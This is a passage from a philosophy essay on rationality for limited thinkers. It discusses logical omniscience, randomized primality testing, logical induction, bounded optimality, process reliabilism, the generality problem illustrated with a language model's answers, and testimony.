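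P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1, and 1 + 1 = 2 entails that 2^31 − 1 is prime, so P(2^31 − 1 is prime) = 1.

Philosophers call a thinker logically omniscient if she is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. If a number is prime, a coherent thinker gives that fact probability 1 whatever her evidence, so nothing she learns could make her more confident of it. Garrabrant and his colleagues mention that they were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, the unproved claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. Zhang's proof would have given a coherent thinker no evidence either way.

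If we compare people only by their credences, someone who tosses a coin and becomes certain that 2^31 − 1 is prime does as well as Euler, who proved it. Both do better than someone who remembers reading that it is prime but, allowing for misprints, is only 95 per cent confident.

In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (2015), Declan Smithies defends the view that rationality requires logical omniscience. In his view, logical facts alone justify everyone in believing logical truths, and people need reasoning and understanding only to use the justification they already have. One argument for the requirement starts with easy cases. Someone who doubts that if it is raining then it is raining seems irrational. Harder truths, such as that 2^31 − 1 is prime if a few axioms of arithmetic hold, differ from this one mainly in how much work people need to do to see them. Any line between easy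 and hard truths would reflect the capacities of human brains, not anything about logic.

Smithies can also distinguish Euler from the coin-tosser. Both have propositional justification for being certain, but only Euler's certainty is well founded. This is a fair answer, but it relies on a standard for how people hold their beliefs rather than on the ideal credence.

Critics usually object to requiring omniscience because nobody can achieve it. Defenders can reply that an unreachable ideal is still an ideal, as perfect fairness perhaps is. But Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every computation, whether it will ever stop, so no computer, however fast, could work out every mathematical truth.

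A more practical defence, which Jackson reports in *Settling the Unsettled*, comes from the philosopher Julia Staffel, who holds that the nearer limited thinkers come to the ideal, the more of its benefits they get. But whether they benefit depends on how they get closer. Suppose someone has no idea whether 2^31 − 1 is prime. She would pay 50p for a ticket that returns £1 if it is, and 50p for a ticket that returns £1 if it isn't. The ideal prices are £1 and nothing. If she raises the first price to £1 and leaves the second alone, her prices are closer to the ideal overall, but she would now pay £1.50 for a pair of tickets that can return only £1. To improve safely, she must raise one price and lower the other, but which one she should raise depends on whether the number is prime, which she doesn't know.

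### Ten rounds of a randomized test

There is a method that works far better than a coin and takes much less effort than thousands of divisions. Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed a test that uses random choices, and it is simplest for numbers that, like 2^31 − 1, are one less than a multiple of four. To test such a number n, the tester goes through one or more rounds of these steps:

1. Choose a whole number a at random from 1 to n − 1.
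2. Raise a to the power (n − 1)/2 and find the remainder on division by n.
3. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes the round. Otherwise n is composite, meaning not prime.

If n is prime, it passes every round. Squaring the number from step 2 gives a^(n − 1), which leaves a remainder of 1 by Fermat's little theorem. Because n is prime, a number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 must leave a remainder of 1 or n − 1. For 2^31 − 1, a round takes fewer than 60 multiplications, because repeated squaring reaches high powers quickly.

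Composite numbers sometimes pass too. Take 2^11 − 1, or 2,047, which is 23 × 89, and suppose that the tester happens to choose a = 2. She has to raise 2 to the power 1,023, which is 11 × 93. Since 2^11 is 2,048 and leaves a remainder of 1, so does 2^1023, and 2,047 passes. Of the 2,046 numbers she could have chosen, 242 let it through, or about 12 per cent. No odd composite number gets through for more than a quarter of the choices. The probability that a given composite number passes ten independent rounds is therefore at most

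(1/4)^10 = 4^−10 = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million.

Suppose 2^31 − 1 has passed ten rounds. Ten random choices of a would all let a composite number through at most one time in a million. This doesn't mean that 2^31 − 1 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being composite, because it was prime before the tester started and only her choices of a are random.

The tester needs to know what sort of numbers she is testing to turn this figure into a degree of confidence about a particular number. Roughly one in eleven odd numbers of about this size is prime. If she tests 11 million of them, about a million are prime, and all of these pass. She should expect at most about ten of the 10 million composite numbers to pass. So up to one in 100,000 numbers that pass may be composite, which is ten times the test's error rate. If someone gives her only composite numbers, every number that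 passes will be composite, although the test's error rate is the same.

Her confidence also depends on how she chose the values of a. Someone who uses a = 2 in all ten rounds will see 2,047 pass ten times. Her record will look just like the record for a prime, but it is no stronger evidence than a single pass. The ten passes are also not a proof that others could check, unlike a primality certificate.

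Hedden could reply that the tester's present evidence includes what she knows about how she chose, and that this is what matters. That seems right, but it doesn't give him the credence he needs. If the rational prior is coherent, synchronic conditionalization requires her to be certain whether or not she ran the test. A sensible tester with only this evidence will be about 99.999 per cent confident. The only reason Hedden's rule gives for preferring that to 50 per cent after ten passes is that it is closer to 1.

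### Judging procedures

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied how people with limited time and information make decisions, distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. An action is substantively rational when it suits the person's goals and circumstances. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) quotes Simon's definition of procedural rationality: "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

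Thorstad gives the example of a traveller looking for a hotel near a conference. She decides she wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all these conditions. Simon called this satisficing. It saves effort, but she may pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and book a barely adequate one for almost $150. If someone pointed this out, she would probably change her mind. She seems to have made a bad decision even though she chose a sensible way to make it.

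Her booking is procedurally rational by Simon's definition, because it came from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad calls this indirection, since it evaluates an action by evaluating the deliberation behind it. He prefers level separation, which compares her booking with other bookings and her satisficing with other ways of deciding. Because the effort of deciding counts only in the second comparison, she may have decided in the best way and still booked the wrong room.

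Thorstad supports this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5 cents. They have replaced "$1 more than the ball" with "$1", which is a bad way to reason. But Thorstad cites evidence that they are aware they might be wrong. Relying on quick thinking despite this risk can be reasonable, because checking everything would take too much effort. If so, people manage their thinking well but reason badly about the ball and end up with a bad belief. Under indirection, good management would make the reasoning and the belief rational too, which Thorstad thinks is clearly wrong.

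Computer scientists face a version of this problem when they design machines that must act in time. Russell and Subramanian compare four standards in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

| Standard | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Always take the action with the best expected result | Working this out takes time, so no real agent can do it except in trivial surroundings |
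| Calculative rationality | Eventually find the action that was best when deliberation began | A chess program might take 10^50 times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | Choose the best combination of computation and action for each decision | Choosing the computation can be harder than the original problem |
| Bounded optimality | Run the best program that the machine can run in its surroundings | Someone has to find the program |

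They favour a standard called bounded optimality. An agent is bounded optimal if no other program its machine could run would do better overall in its surroundings. Its program may still sometimes choose a worse action than another program would have chosen. The designer of a machine that has to sort thousands of large numbers into primes and composites may therefore do best to install the randomized test, even though it will occasionally label a composite number as prime.

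The best program for a limited machine need not imitate an unlimited agent. Russell and Subramanian give an example from game theory, in which two players know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. If both have unlimited computing power, the only stable outcome is that they betray each other every time. But Abraham Neyman showed that if the players are simple machines with limited memory, they can reach a stable outcome in which they mostly cooperate, and so do better than if they had copied the unlimited players.

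Bounded optimality depends heavily on what the program is for. If a machine will only ever have to answer whether 2^31 − 1 is prime, the best program just prints "yes", though nobody would say that it has reasoned well. The program looks bad only when we consider other numbers. Russell and Subramanian care first about behaviour, writing that "what counts in the first instance is what it does", and they deliberately leave open whether an agent needs to reason at all. So they evaluate the program as a whole, rather than each action, by the actions it produces.

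### Prices that no trader can beat for ever

Garrabrant and his colleagues proposed a standard for how confident to be in a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved. They developed it from the idea that people with irrational credences can lose money.

In its original form, this idea again requires omniscience. If the recaller will buy or sell a ticket for 95p that pays £1 if 2^31 − 1 is prime, anyone who has done the divisions can buy it for a certain 5p profit. In a shorter account of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with noticing that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. They therefore require only that a thinker be protected against traders with limited computing power.

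Garrabrant and his colleagues consider a computer that slowly proves one theorem after another, and a reasoner who each day sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence. The price is her credence in the sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A trader follows a rule for buying and selling at the day's prices, and must be able to work out the rule for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. He exploits the reasoner if his possible winnings grow without limit while his possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits her. Garrabrant and his colleagues prove that, for any theorem-proving program, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

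Such a reasoner learns to recognize patterns before anyone proves them. Suppose a simple rule generates a series of true sentences whose proofs get longer and longer. If her prices for them stayed well below $1 forever, a trader could make unlimited profits by continuing to buy shares and waiting for the proofs. So her price for each new sentence in the series must approach $1, often long before the computer has proved it. Garrabrant and his colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

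If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7. A coherent thinker would give that claim a probability of 0 or 1. The reasoner's 10 per cent is much like the tester's confidence that her number is prime. The digit is no more random than her number was, but 10 per cent is the best estimate anyone can make without the time to calculate the digit.

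The criterion applies to the whole sequence of prices, not to any one day. Setting every price to zero on the 23rd day, for example, would ruin the reasoner's beliefs that day, but the sequence would still meet the criterion. The same holds for any finite number of such days. So a person who lives for finitely many days can never break the criterion, however badly she thinks. Garrabrant and his colleagues acknowledge that most of their results hold only in the very long run, and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

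Like conditionalization, the logical induction criterion constrains how beliefs change over time but not the process that changes them, since beliefs that changed by chance could satisfy it. So if logical induction is part of good reasoning, as Garrabrant and his colleagues believe, we can describe that part without referring to the process that produces the beliefs.

### Thorstad on inquiry

In his book *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad applies his approach to inquiry in general. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on the book, he argues that we should evaluate limited thinkers mainly by how they inquire, and that many apparent biases then turn out to be rational. For example, people often estimate a quantity by starting from a first guess and adjusting it as they take in more information, but their estimates tend to stay too close to the guess. Thorstad argues that accepting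 this inaccuracy to save effort can be sensible.

He holds that someone inquires as she should if, given her information, no other way of proceeding would be better. "Better" covers everything of value, including knowledge, understanding, time and money. To inquire rationally, she must also respond correctly to her reasons. Someone who tossed a coin to choose a test for primes, and happened to get the best one, would inquire as she should, but not rationally.

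Thorstad also denies that there are distinctively epistemic norms of inquiry, meaning norms that concern only such things as truth and evidence. Alexandra Peláez objects that this leaves out what makes an inquiry good or bad as an inquiry. Investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but someone who does it can still weigh the counterevidence well or badly. Standards of relevance, evidence and logic seem to apply to her even if the project is pointless. Thorstad replies that an inquiry, like a burglary, can be good of its kind without its being rational to conduct it that way. Even if inquiry has its own standards, he sees no reason to think that they are all epistemic, since similar standards would apply to someone deciding which cereal to buy.

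Z Quanbeck argues that Thorstad's standard is too demanding to show that people are mostly rational, since few people spend their time on the most valuable inquiry open to them, and some read celebrity gossip. Quanbeck would add a separate epistemic standard, on which people inquire rationally if their methods are good at getting them to the truth, even about trivial questions. Thorstad answers that a purely epistemic standard might require even greater sacrifices. One could learn more by copying the philosopher Derek Parfit, who ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth, but Thorstad would rather not live that way. But Quanbeck's standard could apply only to how well someone inquires into a question she has already taken up, and not to what she should do all things considered.

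### In the middle of reasoning

Inquiry takes time, and people form opinions before they finish. When the divider has tried every prime up to 10,000 without finding a divisor, he is more confident that 2^31 − 1 is prime than when he started, but he knows he has no proof. In *Unfinished Business*, Staffel (2025) calls attitudes like his transitional, and calls those that conclude reasoning terminal. She argues that different standards apply to each: pro tem rationality for transitional attitudes and pro toto rationality for terminal ones. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel argues that credences and suspended judgment can be transitional or terminal, but that belief is appropriate only at the end of reasoning. On this view, the divider may be fairly confident partway through that the number is prime, but he shouldn't yet believe it.

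This distinction offers another way to deal with rational delay. If the juror's attitudes are transitional during the ten seconds she needs to take in new testimony, the standard for conclusions does not apply to them, so she need not count as irrational while she thinks.

Someone with Hedden's view could accept much of this. An ideal agent would never be halfway through a proof, so it would have no transitional attitudes of this kind, and the standards for them would apply only to limited thinkers. But the distinction is awkward for anyone who judges rationality one moment at a time. Two people with the same evidence may be equally confident that the number is prime, though one is still dividing and the other has stopped for good. If different standards apply to them, it is because their confidence plays different roles in a course of reasoning. Hedden would have to find that difference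 in their present states of mind, perhaps in what each intends to do next.

In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad separates norms of belief, which concern what the divider should believe now, from norms of inquiry, which concern whether he should go on dividing. Transitional attitudes are hard to place in this scheme because they are both opinions about the answer and part of the work of finding it. Staffel discusses the general issue in *On the Relationship between Attitude and Process Norms* (2026), her comments in *Philosophical Studies* on Thorstad's book, and Thorstad has written a *Reply to Commentators* for the same journal.

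### Why limits don't settle the dispute

An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of these standards for procedures. Russell and Subramanian rank programs by how well they perform, Thorstad ranks ways of inquiring by the value of what they promote, and Quanbeck's epistemic standard is about getting to the truth. Even Simon's definition of procedural rationality is compatible with the instrumental view. Some utilitarians hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that have the best results. Someone could similarly hold that a choice is rational only if it comes from appropriate deliberation, and that deliberation is appropriate if it tends to produce good choices without taking too much time or effort. Reasoning well would then be part of what makes a choice rational, but it would matter only for its results.

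Michael Titelbaum takes a similar position on belief. He thinks people reason in order to meet synchronic demands, such as having consistent beliefs that fit their evidence, and that keeping beliefs stable is valuable because reasoning would not work without it. But he denies that the resulting diachronic norms reduce to synchronic ones, since whether someone meets them depends on how her attitudes at different times relate. One can therefore reject Hedden's claim that time-slices are all that matter and still explain the value of good reasoning by its results.

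Limited thinkers are a problem for Hedden's order of explanation, which starts with the right credence rather than with good reasoning. It is hard to explain why the tester should be about 99.999 per cent confident without mentioning her test, or why 10 per cent is right for a digit of π without mentioning what people can work out in the time they have. If good procedures help to explain which credences are right for limited thinkers, Goldman and Turri have the better account of such thinkers. Hedden can answer that these credences are only the best that limited thinkers can manage, and that full rationality would still require certainty. He would then need a separate theory of which of two uncertain people is thinking better, which is what most people want from a theory of rationality.

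This doesn't yet help the constitutive view. It explains the standards for reasoning by people's limits, and Hedden already agrees that thinkers with limited time and memory need to reason. A defender of the constitutive view has to find something wrong with bad reasoning that would remain even if it were just as accurate and took no more time or effort. Peláez's standards of relevance and evidence might provide this, if breaking them made the resulting belief less rational and not just the inquiry worse as an inquiry. Thorstad's own condition that a rational inquirer must respond correctly to her reasons is perhaps more promising. The person who tosses a coin and happens to choose the best test for primes gets the same results, with the same time and effort, as someone who chooses it for good reasons. If she is still less rational, and we can't explain this by how she would do on other occasions,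 then responding to reasons matters for its own sake.

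## Whether a reliable process adds anything to a true answer

If someone tosses a coin to choose a test for primes and happens to pick the best one, she has not responded to reasons. But we can criticize her without mentioning reasons, because coin tosses often pick the wrong test. Goldman built a theory of justification on criticisms of this kind. His theory, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

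### Justified by its history

Goldman reached the theory by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs and are usually right, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs and are often wrong. More reliable processes also produce better justified beliefs. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing that it is one than someone who glimpsed it from far off, and close looks are right more often. Goldman doesn't specify exactly how reliable a process must be, but it doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

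Inference needs its own condition, because even flawless reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are true. An inferred belief is justified if a conditionally reliable process produced it from justified beliefs. The divider's belief that 2^31 − 1 is prime would therefore not be justified if he had guessed any of the remainders.

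Hedden's theory is what Goldman calls a "Current Time-Slice" theory, on which only the believer's present condition matters to whether a belief is justified. Goldman thinks the belief's history matters. Two people may now be exactly alike, both having forgotten where they learned that tigers are native to Asia. If one learned it from an encyclopedia and the other from a known liar, then on Goldman's view only the first is justified in believing it.

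Goldman makes process part of what justification is, as the constitutive view does with reasoning. But the process doesn't have to be reasoning, and the believer doesn't have to be able to inspect it or know that it is reliable. Professor Instinct's beliefs would be justified as long as his instincts usually led him to the truth. Goldman also values processes because they produce true beliefs, as an instrumentalist would, so his theory does not imply that process matters for its own sake.

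Professor Lucky forms her beliefs at random and is always right. Whether her method is reliable depends on what it means to say that a process "tends" to produce true beliefs. Her method is perfectly reliable if most of the beliefs a process actually produces need to be true, but unreliable if the process must also do well in other realistic circumstances. Goldman left this open because he thought our ordinary idea of justification is vague about it. Anyone who agrees with Lenman about Lucky has a reason to choose the more demanding reading.

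### Norman the clairvoyant

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects but has no evidence that he is, or that clairvoyance is possible. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York City. He has no other information about where the president is. By Goldman's principle his belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly isn't.

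Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, sets out BonJour's reasons. If Norman thinks he is clairvoyant and relies on this, he does so without grounds, so his belief about the president is irrational too. If he doesn't think he is clairvoyant, then as far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the belief as a hunch.

Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his belief, because if he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his hunches kept turning out to be true. Beddor tests this reply on a baby whose clairvoyance leads him to believe that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to notice whether his hunches come true, yet Beddor thinks his belief is justified. If so, Norman's fault is ignoring what he should have learned from experience, not lacking an argument for trusting his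 clairvoyance.

This reply requires reliabilists to explain how other information can undermine a belief that a reliable process produced. Goldman proposed that a belief isn't justified if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led her to give it up. Beddor objects with the case of Dina, who sees a red sculpture. A museum employee tells her that it is a white sculpture under red lights, but the curator then tells her that his colleague is thinking of a different exhibit. Dina may now go back to believing that the sculpture is red. But she could still have used the reliable process of believing what museum staff tell her, and if she had believed the employee, she would have given up her belief. Beddor prefers to treat the inputs to a person's reliable processes as her reasons, and to allow one reason to defeat another. The curator's word then defeats his colleague's,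 so what Dina sees again justifies her belief.

Jack Lyons suggests that the problem with Norman's belief is the origin of his clairvoyance. BonJour doesn't say how Norman got this power, but readers tend to imagine an accident or a surgical prank. Lyons thinks that an alien whose species had evolved clairvoyance would be justified in relying on it, because the ability would have developed from a combination of innate constraints and learning. Beddor answers with an alien who is born without the ability and acquires it an hour later from radioactive waste. Her beliefs seem just as justified as those of the other aliens.

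Other reliabilists accept that people can be justified in believing something without being able to give reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Amia Srinivasan's example of Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, who leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, though she can't point to anything he did. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up subtle cues. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows this and that her belief is justified. Nour, like Norman, has no argument for her belief, so if Srinivasan is right, BonJour requires too much. Goldman's reply also explains why we judge the two cases differently, since Nour has no reason to doubt that people can sense hostility, but Norman has good reason to doubt that he is clairvoyant.

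### The deceived thinker

Norman is reliable but seems unjustified, and Renée is the reverse. Her experiences are just like an ordinary person's and she reasons carefully from them, but an evil demon causes them, and almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Her careful reasoning is therefore unreliable in her world. Still, when she seems to see a tree, it is hard to deny that she is justified in believing there is one. Hedden can easily accept this, because Renée's beliefs fit her evidence.

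Some reliabilists deny that Renée is justified and say she is merely blameless, like a driver who unknowingly speeds because the speedometer has just failed. Beddor finds this unsatisfying because it is hard to say what else she should believe. It would be no more sensible for her to believe that there was no tree, or to have no opinion.

Lyons gives the demon's victim credit for her reasoning, which is conditionally reliable even though the demon supplies it with false premises. That credit doesn't extend to her belief that there is a tree, because she doesn't infer it from other beliefs. Conditional reliability may also not be worth much by itself. For example, someone reasons in a conditionally reliable way if they believe that the moon is made of cheese, believe that techno is the highest form of art, and infer that both are true.

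We can also keep the judgment that Renée is justified and change the circumstances in which a process has to be reliable. Goldman considered this in 1979 in response to an imagined case in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking would be reliable in that demon's world, but many people would still call the beliefs it produces unjustified. They may be judging a process by how well it works in our world, where perception is reliable and wishful thinking is not. But then Renée's demon could judge us by how well perception works in his world, and correctly say that our beliefs about what we see are unjustified.

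In 1986 Goldman proposed instead that a process must be reliable in normal worlds, those that fit our general beliefs about what the world is like. This deals with Renée, and also with Norman, since most people believe that clairvoyance doesn't work. It doesn't help with Keith Lehrer's character Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Truetemp's head that gives him exactly correct beliefs about the temperature, and he has never checked them. People have no general beliefs about such devices, and this one would work in our world.

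More recent versions define normal conditions as those in which a process can perform its function. The function of vision, for example, is to represent our surroundings accurately, because that is why creatures like us have it. But if Renée's ancestors had always lived under the demon, their vision would never have represented anything accurately, so it could not have acquired this function. Her belief about the tree would then be unjustified, even if her experiences were the same as ours.

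Juan Comesaña would also require a justified belief to rest on evidence. This may rule out Norman's belief, unless his hunches count as evidence, but it can't make Renée's beliefs justified, because she already has plenty of evidence and lacks only reliability.

### One answer, many processes

Reliabilists also have to say which process they are talking about. When Smith looks out of her window and comes to believe there is a maple tree outside, the process she uses can be described as perception, vision, vision in good light, or vision on a Tuesday afternoon. Each of these has its own success rate. Goldman saw this difficulty, now known as the generality problem, in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman turned it into a major objection in 1998.

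An AI model's answers raise the same problem, even if the model has no beliefs. Suppose a programmer gives a model a short function that counts the days between two dates, and asks whether it handles leap years correctly. She tells the model to try some sample dates first, and says she expects the function to be fine. The model correctly answers "yes". The figures below are hypothetical, as is the rule that a reliable process must be right at least 80 per cent of the time.

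| Class that includes this answer | Right answers in the class (hypothetical) | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| By model: all its answers to coding questions | 90% | Yes |
| By task: its answers about whether code for dates is correct | 65% | No |
| By task and part of the prompt: the same, when the user asks it to try sample dates | 85% | Yes |
| By task and more of the prompt: the same, when the user also says she expects "yes" | 70% | No |
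| By exact prompt, with software that always picks the likeliest next word | 100% | Yes |

The answer and the computation behind it are the same in every row, yet the verdict changes four times. The process in the last row counts as reliable only because this particular answer is right. The model would give the same answer every time it was asked the same thing in the same way, so the success rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. If we always chose the narrowest class, every true answer would come from a reliable process, however poor the process was. Always choosing the broadest class would ignore the fact that the model is bad at dates.

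Some processes are less sensitive to how we classify their results. The limit on the randomized primality test's error rate applies to each composite number it tests, so it holds however we group the numbers. We have no such guarantee for a model's answers about code.

One proposed solution is to classify ways of forming beliefs by the categories people naturally use. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people who see a picture of a Labrador usually call it a dog, not a Labrador or an animal. Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson suggest that people also describe ways of forming beliefs at a middle level of generality. Jönsson showed participants clips from the television series *CSI* and asked how a character had come to believe something. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half the participants used the same verb. In a second experiment, some participants rated how reliable the characters'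 ways of forming beliefs were, others rated how justified the beliefs were, and the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated. This is some evidence that people share a way of classifying human thinking. But it may not extend to the programmer's question, since people are much less used to describing how language models reach their answers.

Lyons draws on cognitive science instead. He identifies the process with the complete algorithm that produced the belief, together with the psychological variables that affected it, such as how the thinker divided her attention. A language model chooses one word after another whatever the question is, so to classify its answer to the programmer as Lyons recommends, we would need to know what the model had learned to do with questions like hers.

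Kelly Becker's solution is to choose the narrowest process that helped cause the belief and could have worked on any subject matter. If the programmer's remark that she expected "yes" had no effect on the answer, we could leave it out of the description. The requirement about subject matter goes back to Goldman, who wanted to exclude processes such as believing whatever the Pope says. The requirement would rule out the last row of the table, but arguably also the class of answers about dates, which the programmer would want to know about.

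Comesaña argues that everyone already needs an account of what a belief is based on, and that reliabilists can use the same account to pick out the process that produced the belief. For Smith, the process would be believing, on the basis of her evidence, that there is a maple tree. Beddor replies that we can describe her evidence in as many ways as her process, for instance as a visual experience or as a visual experience of a maple leaf with five lobes. But if he is right, non-reliabilists face the generality problem too. Anyone who says that the coin-tosser's belief is badly based has to say whether she based it on a coin toss, on a random choice, or on the first method that came to mind.

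### Good espresso from a bad machine

Suppose we have settled which process produced a true belief, and that it is reliable. Linda Zagzebski argues that this makes the belief no more valuable, just as a good espresso is no better for coming from a reliable machine. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out the argument, which is about knowledge, as follows:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
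2. If a belief is true, its value does not increase because a reliable process produced it.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than true belief that an unreliable process produced.

The conclusion is surprising, since most people think that knowledge is better than a lucky guess. Plato raised the question in the *Meno*, where Socrates points out that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there as well as knowledge will. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Most philosophers who raise it reject the first premise, and so reject reliabilism about knowledge.

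Zagzebski's comparison supports the second premise only if truth is all that matters in a belief, as taste may be all that matters in an espresso. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* points out, the problem therefore seems to affect any theory on which whatever knowledge requires beyond true belief is valuable only as a means to truth. Someone who values good evidence only because it leads to true beliefs faces the same problem.

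J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis think the argument proves too much. If reliability adds nothing to a true belief because the belief is already true, it should also add nothing to a false belief, which has already missed the truth. Justification would then never make a belief better. An instrumentalist could perhaps accept this and say that reliability is worth having when we choose how to find something out, before we know whether we will succeed.

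### What reliability is worth tomorrow

Goldman and Olsson give two replies, of which Olsson prefers the first and Goldman the second. The first is that reliability makes future true beliefs more likely. On this reply, reliability is more like a lottery ticket that might win a second thousand dollars, which adds something to the thousand dollars one already has, than like a certificate for a lump of gold in a bank, which adds nothing to the value of the gold.

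Suppose the road to Larissa forks twice, and a driver relies on a navigation system that gives the right directions at the first fork. If the system is reliable and right 95 per cent of the time, it has a 95 per cent chance of being right at the second fork too. If it chooses at random between the two roads, its chance is only 50 per cent. The driver has a true belief at the first fork in either case, but is better off with the reliable system.

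This extra value depends on four conditions, which Goldman and Olsson think are usually met. Similar problems must come up again, the method must still be available, the person must be likely to use it again, and it must work on the new problems too. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that the reply depends on facts about the future that could have been otherwise, rather than on the nature of knowledge. Goldman and Olsson had already argued that knowledge need not always be more valuable than mere true belief, just as money is good to have even though some people are murdered for theirs.

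The extra value may not belong to the true belief at all. If a kitchen has a reliable espresso machine but a guest happens to make today's good cup on an unreliable one, tomorrow's cup can still come from the reliable machine. Further success is likely if the reliable machine is available and gets used, whether or not it made today's cup. Goldman and Olsson can reply that people usually keep using whatever has worked for them, so the machine that made today's cup is likely to be the one used tomorrow.

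Goldman's favourite reply is a psychological hypothesis that people first value reliable processes because they lead to true beliefs, but may come to value them for their own sake. Similarly, we may first have valued good motives because they lead to good actions, but now we think better of a good action if it has a good motive. This doesn't happen with everything useful, since nobody thinks a headache's disappearance is better because aspirin caused it. Goldman and Olsson admit that there is no rigorous evidence for the hypothesis. Even if it is true, it explains why people value reliability for its own sake but leaves open whether they should.

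### Hitting the target by skill

Ernest Sosa and John Greco think that a success is worth more when it comes from a person's own ability. Their approach, virtue epistemology, explains knowledge by the thinker's intellectual virtues, or abilities. Sosa compares an archer who hits the target by skill with one whose arrow would have missed if a gust had not blown it back on course. Both hit the target, but only the skilled archer deserves credit. Greco similarly holds that someone who knows something is responsible for getting it right. On this view, the divider's true belief is better than the coin-tosser's, even if neither ever thinks about another number.

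Zagzebski holds that a cause can't pass its value on to a separate product, so she treats knowing as a state that includes how the thinker reached the truth, just as an action includes its motive. But this may not be necessary. People value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana more than an exact copy, and they value it for its own sake, although the two differ only in their history. A true belief could also be worth more because of how it was formed.

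Goldman and Olsson object that credit doesn't distinguish knowledge from justified true belief. Suppose two people have the same good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and each infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In the first case Jones does own a Ford, while in the second he doesn't, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Both people reason equally well and reach the truth, but only the first has knowledge. Sosa could answer that the second person deserves credit for her reasoning but not for being right, since she was right by coincidence. Zagzebski also requires a love of truth, and Goldman and Olsson object that a dog can know where it buried a bone without one.

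An instrumentalist can fully accept the reply about future true beliefs, because it values reliability only for its results. Hedden would only need to replace true beliefs with beliefs that the evidence supports. He could also accept Goldman's psychological hypothesis, as an explanation of why good reasoning only seems to matter for its own sake. Sosa and Greco's reply belongs with the constitutive view, since they value success through ability for more than what it leads to. But the ability need not be reasoning, since on their view a person also deserves credit for success through good eyesight. Their reply therefore supports the constitutive view of reasoning only where reasoning is the ability that produced the answer.

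Goldman and Olsson mention the case of someone who learns a method, uses it once successfully, and then loses it through a stroke. If her answer is worth more than an equally true guess, the extra value can't come from later answers, because there won't be any. Sosa can say it comes from her having reached the truth by her own skill. Greco would find this harder to say, because he requires a knower's abilities to be stable. An instrumentalist has to say her answer was worth no more than the guess, and that people think otherwise only because skills like hers usually last.

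## What a person needs in order to rely on a model's answer

Someone who reaches the truth by her own skill may deserve credit for it, but a person who hears the answer from her didn't work it out himself and needs some basis for believing her. People who read a model's answer are in the listener's position. Philosophers disagree about how much this basis depends on the source and how much on what the listener knows about the source.

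### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Philosophers call it testimony when one person tells another something and the other believes it on her word. A natural view of testimony, called the transmission view, is that a listener can't gain knowledge or justification from a speaker who lacks it. If this view applied to models, nobody could learn anything by taking a model's word for it unless the model had knowledge or justified beliefs.

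Carter and Nickel discuss a well-known counterexample by Jennifer Lackey in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a primary-school teacher, rejects evolutionary theory because of her religious faith. She admits that the evidence for it is overwhelming, and she thinks she has a duty to teach whatever the evidence supports. So she consults reliable books, writes accurate notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils believe her and seem to know it as a result, although Stella can't know it because she doesn't believe it. She has propositional but not doxastic justification for what she teaches.

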